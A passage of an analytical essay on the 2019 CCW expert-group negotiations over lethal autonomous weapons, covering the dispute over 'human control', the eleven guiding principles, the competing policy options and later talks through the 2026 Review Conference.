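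Mary Wareham, speaking that day for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected to the "downplaying of human control" (Human Rights Watch, *Statement on Options for the Way Forward*, 2019). According to Human Rights Watch, more than a dozen states had raised the importance of human control during the day, and the latest draft recommendations contained a new reference to it.

The reference to human control was removed during Wednesday's session, which lasted until 03:08 on Thursday morning. Accounts differ on who was responsible. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase, and that Brazil and Costa Rica were among the critics. Acheson reports that France, Russia and the United Kingdom also objected to any mention of it, particularly in the new guiding principle. These states accepted "consideration of the human element"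 instead. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried unsuccessfully to restore the term. The two accounts are compatible, since several states can object while one insists most strongly, and the consensus rule allowed any single state to block the term.

The French and British objections are surprising. France's armed forces minister had said earlier that year that the country would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that could "escape any form of human control", and the United Kingdom had built its March statement around the term. They may have objected because a government can decide what a term means in its own speeches, but other states may hold it to their meaning in an agreed text. Acheson suspected that these governments objected because they were already developing such weapons. A week earlier, the British government had invited proposals for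 unmanned autonomous military systems that could work in challenging environments.

Acheson also thought the chair had treated the two sides unequally. Weapons reviews had come under attack too, but the chair kept them in the report because they had wide support, and human control arguably had more. The likely reason for the difference is that the United States considered reviews essential and would not accept "human control". In the early hours of Thursday, the American delegation said it was open to discussing human control in future. Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile took this to mean the subject would be central in 2020.

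### What principle (c) requires

The Group did agree on an additional guiding principle, (c), but it concerns "human-machine interaction". This interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life and "should ensure" that the weapon's potential use complies with international law, in particular IHL. When deciding on its "quality and extent", states should consider factors including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole.

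Interaction is a much weaker word than control, since pressing a start button counts as interacting with a machine. The principle partly compensates by making legal compliance the purpose of the interaction, a link that Article 36 welcomed. Article 36 also read the reference to operational context as implying that at least some of the interaction must happen when people can take that context into account. But it pointed out that "operational context" could mean one specific operation or something as broad as use at sea. It called the principle a useful addition, "but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

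The bigger problem is that principle (c) is circular. It requires whatever interaction will ensure compliance with the law, but states disagreed about what the law requires, so every state in the table could apply the principle to the loitering weapon and keep its original answer. It does not require human involvement at any particular stage or mention supervision, the ability to intervene or the timing of human judgement. It refers to the weapon "as a whole", although the majority had been most concerned about the critical functions. It also omits the ethical case for human agency, though the introduction to the principles mentions "relevant ethical perspectives".

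The report did keep the phrase "elements of control and judgement", and listed the type and degree of human responsibility, judgement or control among the matters that states still had to clarify. The ICRC welcomed the new principle but said its primary concern was still the loss of human control over the use of force.

### Japan's "effective consensus"

Japan wrote in its March working paper that "there is an effective consensus that meaningful human control is essential". In its statement on the item, *Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), the EU also spoke of a broad consensus on retaining human control. The August negotiation proved Japan wrong by the CCW's own standard of consensus. Japan's claim was already doubtful in March, since the United States had consistently rejected the term "meaningful human control" and Israel sided with Russia that same afternoon. Acheson quoted the claim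 with approval and named only Australia and Russia as exceptions.

Japan was closer to the truth about the underlying idea. Russia assigned the decision to a human planner, the United States required human judgment, and every delegation accepted that people remain responsible for the use of weapons. But the chair's summary records no shared understanding of human control, and supporters of human control disagreed about what a person must do during an attack. The Netherlands wanted meaningful human control but thought a legal obligation to maintain it was unfeasible while states disagreed about the concept.

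If the United States had given way in August, the report would have contained the term, but states would still have had to agree on what it meant. Three years later, UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) still listed the meaning of control among the Group's most contentious topics. By then it was widely accepted that people can limit an autonomous weapon through its settings, the environment in which they use it, and their interaction with it during use.

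## The policy options and the road to the eleven Guiding Principles

On Wednesday, 27 March, delegations discussed agenda item 5(e), on what states should do about the weapons. Proposals ranged from a treaty to no new measures at all. *Will the "insignificant states" please stand up* (Acheson, 2019) reports that calls for a treaty were most prominent in the morning, but by the afternoon supporters of non-binding declarations or of no action dominated the discussion.

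### A binding treaty

States could add a protocol to the CCW or negotiate a separate treaty, and either could ban some weapons and regulate others. Acheson lists Austria, Algeria, Pakistan, South Africa, eight Latin American states and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) among those that thought it was time to negotiate. Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland shared their concerns to some extent.

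The best argument for a treaty was that governments give up a weapon more easily before their armed forces depend on it. Only a treaty would legally bind them to do so. Peru asked how much suffering diplomats could have prevented by dealing with landmines and cluster bombs sooner.

The United Kingdom replied that a treaty "would not have any practical effect". The Netherlands warned that rushing into an agreement, even a political one, could weaken existing legal protections. This could happen if a treaty banned only a few weapons and states assumed everything else was allowed. Brazil answered that a new treaty would not harm states that already obey the law. But this does not address the objection of the United States, which considered many uses of autonomy lawful and useful and would have lost some of them under a broad ban. The United States also worried about the "stigmatisation of technology".

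When the meeting opened, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 28 states in favour of a ban. This is consistent with Acheson's total of 29 in August, after Jordan had joined. The 28 included China, which in April 2018 had called only for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, not on developing or producing them. China also defined these weapons very narrowly. One of its conditions was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Without China, 27 states favoured a full ban, and not all of them were CCW members. Many others wanted some new law without endorsing a ban.

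Lists of the treaty's opponents differ between sessions because each list covers only the states that spoke against a treaty at that session. The Campaign's August 2018 list consists of Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. For March 2019, Acheson names the United Kingdom instead of South Korea, but this does not mean that either country had changed its mind.

### Non-binding options

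France and Germany had proposed a political declaration in 2017. States would affirm that people should continue to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons. A more detailed code of conduct could follow. Governments could agree on such texts faster than on a treaty, and military powers that would refuse a legal commitment might accept a political one.

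Campaigners objected that states could ignore a declaration or use it as an excuse to stop negotiating. Russia opposed political measures and codes of conduct as well as treaties, which also weakened the case for a declaration. A declaration lost much of its advantage over a treaty if the military powers would not sign either one.

Later events partly support the French and German approach. In autumn 2019 Austria and Ireland started work outside the CCW on a political declaration about explosive weapons in towns and cities. The United States had argued that the subject did not belong in the CCW, but it endorsed the declaration in 2022. In 2023 it issued its own political declaration on the military use of AI, which more than fifty states have endorsed, though neither declaration prohibits any autonomous weapon.

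Western European states in particular promoted another option, which was to improve weapons reviews. Governments could start immediately because many of them already had a legal duty to carry out reviews. But each state would still judge its own weapons, usually in private.

Portugal suggested compiling the existing law that applies to LAWS, following the model of the 2008 Montreux Document, which restates what international law requires of states that deal with private military companies and lists good practices. A compilation would create no new duties, so states that considered existing law sufficient had little reason to refuse. It would also help armed forces that lack specialist lawyers. But it would have to state what the law requires of a commander who launches a weapon and cannot recall it, and states disagreed about that.

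Japan's working paper (WP.3) was the only one of the six March papers devoted to what the Group should produce that year. Japan said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons but saw benefits in autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. It wanted the Group to agree on an outcome document and considered it important that states with the relevant technology take part. The Group more or less reached this modest goal in August, but the document Japan had in mind depended on an agreement about human control that did not exist.

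### No new measures and the "militarily significant states"

The states that opposed any new instrument thought existing law was sufficient and new rules premature. Their best argument was that nobody can write good rules for weapons whose uses and risks are still largely unknown. Russia added that a ban based on morality would artificially divide weapons into "good" and "bad". That argument is weak, since states in the CCW had already singled out blinding lasers for a ban, partly on humanitarian grounds. Pakistan replied to the opposing states that doing nothing was not an option while weapons were becoming more autonomous.

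Finland caused a quarrel by stressing the importance of involving the "militarily significant states", a phrase from the Convention's preamble. Acheson replied that nuclear powers had used the same reasoning for decades to dismiss countries that wanted to ban nuclear weapons, and that the "insignificant" states had negotiated a ban anyway.

The preamble only expresses the wish that all states, especially the militarily significant ones, will join the Convention. It does not give militarily significant states a greater say. Finland still had a practical point, because a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the states most likely to build these weapons. The nuclear ban that Acheson cites has this problem, since no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. The landmine and cluster bomb treaties are better precedents for the campaigners, because many states that had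 these weapons joined and destroyed their stocks.

Acheson thought military power affected the outcome, even though all CCW members have the same veto. Acheson's example was from August, when Russia asked for changes to every paragraph of the draft conclusions, and the chair had the text projected on a screen and tracked the edits.

### From the chair's summaries to the November decision

The March meeting ended without an agreed document. Gjorgjinski's summaries showed where delegations agreed and disagreed, and Acheson stressed that they were not the basis for a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct. When delegations discussed the summaries, one state rejected public conscience as a limit on weapons technology, and another saw human rights as irrelevant.

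The Group formally dropped "possible" from "possible guiding principles" in August, when it recommended that the High Contracting Parties endorse the ten principles from 2018 and the new principle (c). Some accounts credit the March meeting with the change. Delegates may have stopped using the word in discussion that week, but the Group adopted no text then that could have changed the name.

Between the two sessions, the chair turned the summaries into draft conclusions and consulted on them informally, without Russia. His drafts divided future work into legal, technological and military streams and listed possible subjects for each. Negotiators removed the lists on the Tuesday night of the August session. The Group adopted the report at the session that ended at 03:08 on 22 August. The report refers to ethics but does not mention human rights or human dignity.

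The Group left two disputes to the High Contracting Parties: whether to meet for 20, 25 or 30 days over the next two years, and whether its task should include the "development" of a framework for these weapons. Developing a framework suggests that states will eventually write new rules or standards, whereas considering one requires only discussion.

The High Contracting Parties met in November and endorsed the eleven principles. According to Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, they gave the Group ten days in 2020 and provisionally ten to twenty more in 2021. This postponed much of the dispute over meeting time by a year.

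The mandate kept the word "development", but only in a long and cautious sentence. Any recommendations required consensus and were to deal with the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of a framework for these weapons. The mandate also repeated the 2016 instruction to explore and agree on possible recommendations on options. Supporters of a treaty could cite the word "development", while opponents could rely on the rest of the wording. The Campaign called the goal convoluted and ambiguous.

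Delegates negotiated this text behind closed doors, without interpreters or civil society, which Acheson described as unprecedented. Several governments objected. Campaigners could not watch the bargaining, so it is unclear who conceded on "development" and what they got in return.

### The ten other principles

Three of the principles concern law and responsibility. Under (a), IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons, including LAWS. Under (b), people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should consider this throughout a weapon's life. Under (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". This is the closest the principles come to "human control", but "command and control" is an ordinary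 military term for authority over forces and does not imply that anyone can stop a particular weapon.

Another three deal with reviews and safeguards:

- (e) States must review the legality of new weapons. The wording closely follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, but the duty applies only "in accordance with States' obligations", so a state outside the Protocol takes on nothing new.
- (f) When developing or acquiring such weapons, states should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists or other states will obtain them.
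- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.

The last four principles mostly limit what policymakers may do. Under (h), states should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law, an argument the United States favoured. Under (i), policymakers should not describe the weapons in human terms when drafting policy. Under (j), no measure should hamper progress in peaceful autonomous technology or access to it. Under (k), the CCW is an appropriate framework because it seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

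The campaign group Article 36 complained that most of the principles restate duties states already have. This is clearly true of (a) and (e), and largely true of (d). Principles (f) and (g) are more specific than existing treaties, but they set out only what states "should" do. None of the eleven would require a government to cancel a weapons programme.

Gjorgjinski and the SIPRI researchers Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin viewed the principles more favourably, because the text recorded real agreement among states that disagreed about most other things. The best example is principle (b), in which Russia, the United States and the states seeking a ban all accepted in writing that nobody may shift the blame to a machine. But the principles did not bind anyone in later talks, and states could agree partly because each could read the text in its own way. The principles were therefore a starting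 point whose value depended on what states did with them next.

### The principles and the Group since 2019

Progress was slow. The pandemic disrupted the 2020 meetings, and several governments sent written comments on how to put the principles into practice. In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference continued the Group's work but gave it no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the Group met for ten days in 2022, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

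In 2023, the High Contracting Parties gave the Group a more concrete mandate, asking it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The new chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a draft and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his text. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

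The Group held its last two sessions under this mandate on 2–6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and adopted its report by consensus on the final day. The report contains a working description of LAWS, which the Group lacked in 2019. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch explained, in a United Nations transcript of that day, that the description applies to what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. This favours the delegations that had argued in 2019 that lethality depends on effects. He also said that the description still covers a weapon that picks individual targets from a class chosen by people, such as a loitering weapon that searches for radars.

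The description may now be too broad. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and software, equipment that is not itself a weapon could count as part of one because it might supply data for an attack. States might then have to submit it to a weapons review. Earlier drafts avoided this problem by requiring the components to be "functionally integrated".

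The 2026 text goes further than principle (c) on human control. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. The phrase combines the majority's term, "control", with the American term, "judgment", although "human" qualifies only "judgment". Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia also welcomed the report, but a week later it repeated its 2019 position that states should choose the forms of control themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting.

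Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Group recommended that states endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation that was attached to the principles in 2018.

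The Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the elements. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, 16 November 2026, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

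The options from 2019 reappeared in new forms. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats. Under some of the proposed wording, a new protocol would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, which resembles Portugal's idea.

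Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. States agreed to elaborate an instrument, and a group of experts is to report in 2028.

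Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility". Both descriptions are accurate, because the decision neither promises binding rules nor excludes them. But the 2021 mandate had already asked the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", so "elaborate" is not a new commitment, and no treaty followed that earlier mandate.

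States that want to move faster can turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on these weapons. The consultations took place in New York in May 2025. Russia voted against them, and in September 2026 it told the preparatory meeting that discussing the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive. Principle (k) only partly supports this position, since it describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" rather than the only one.
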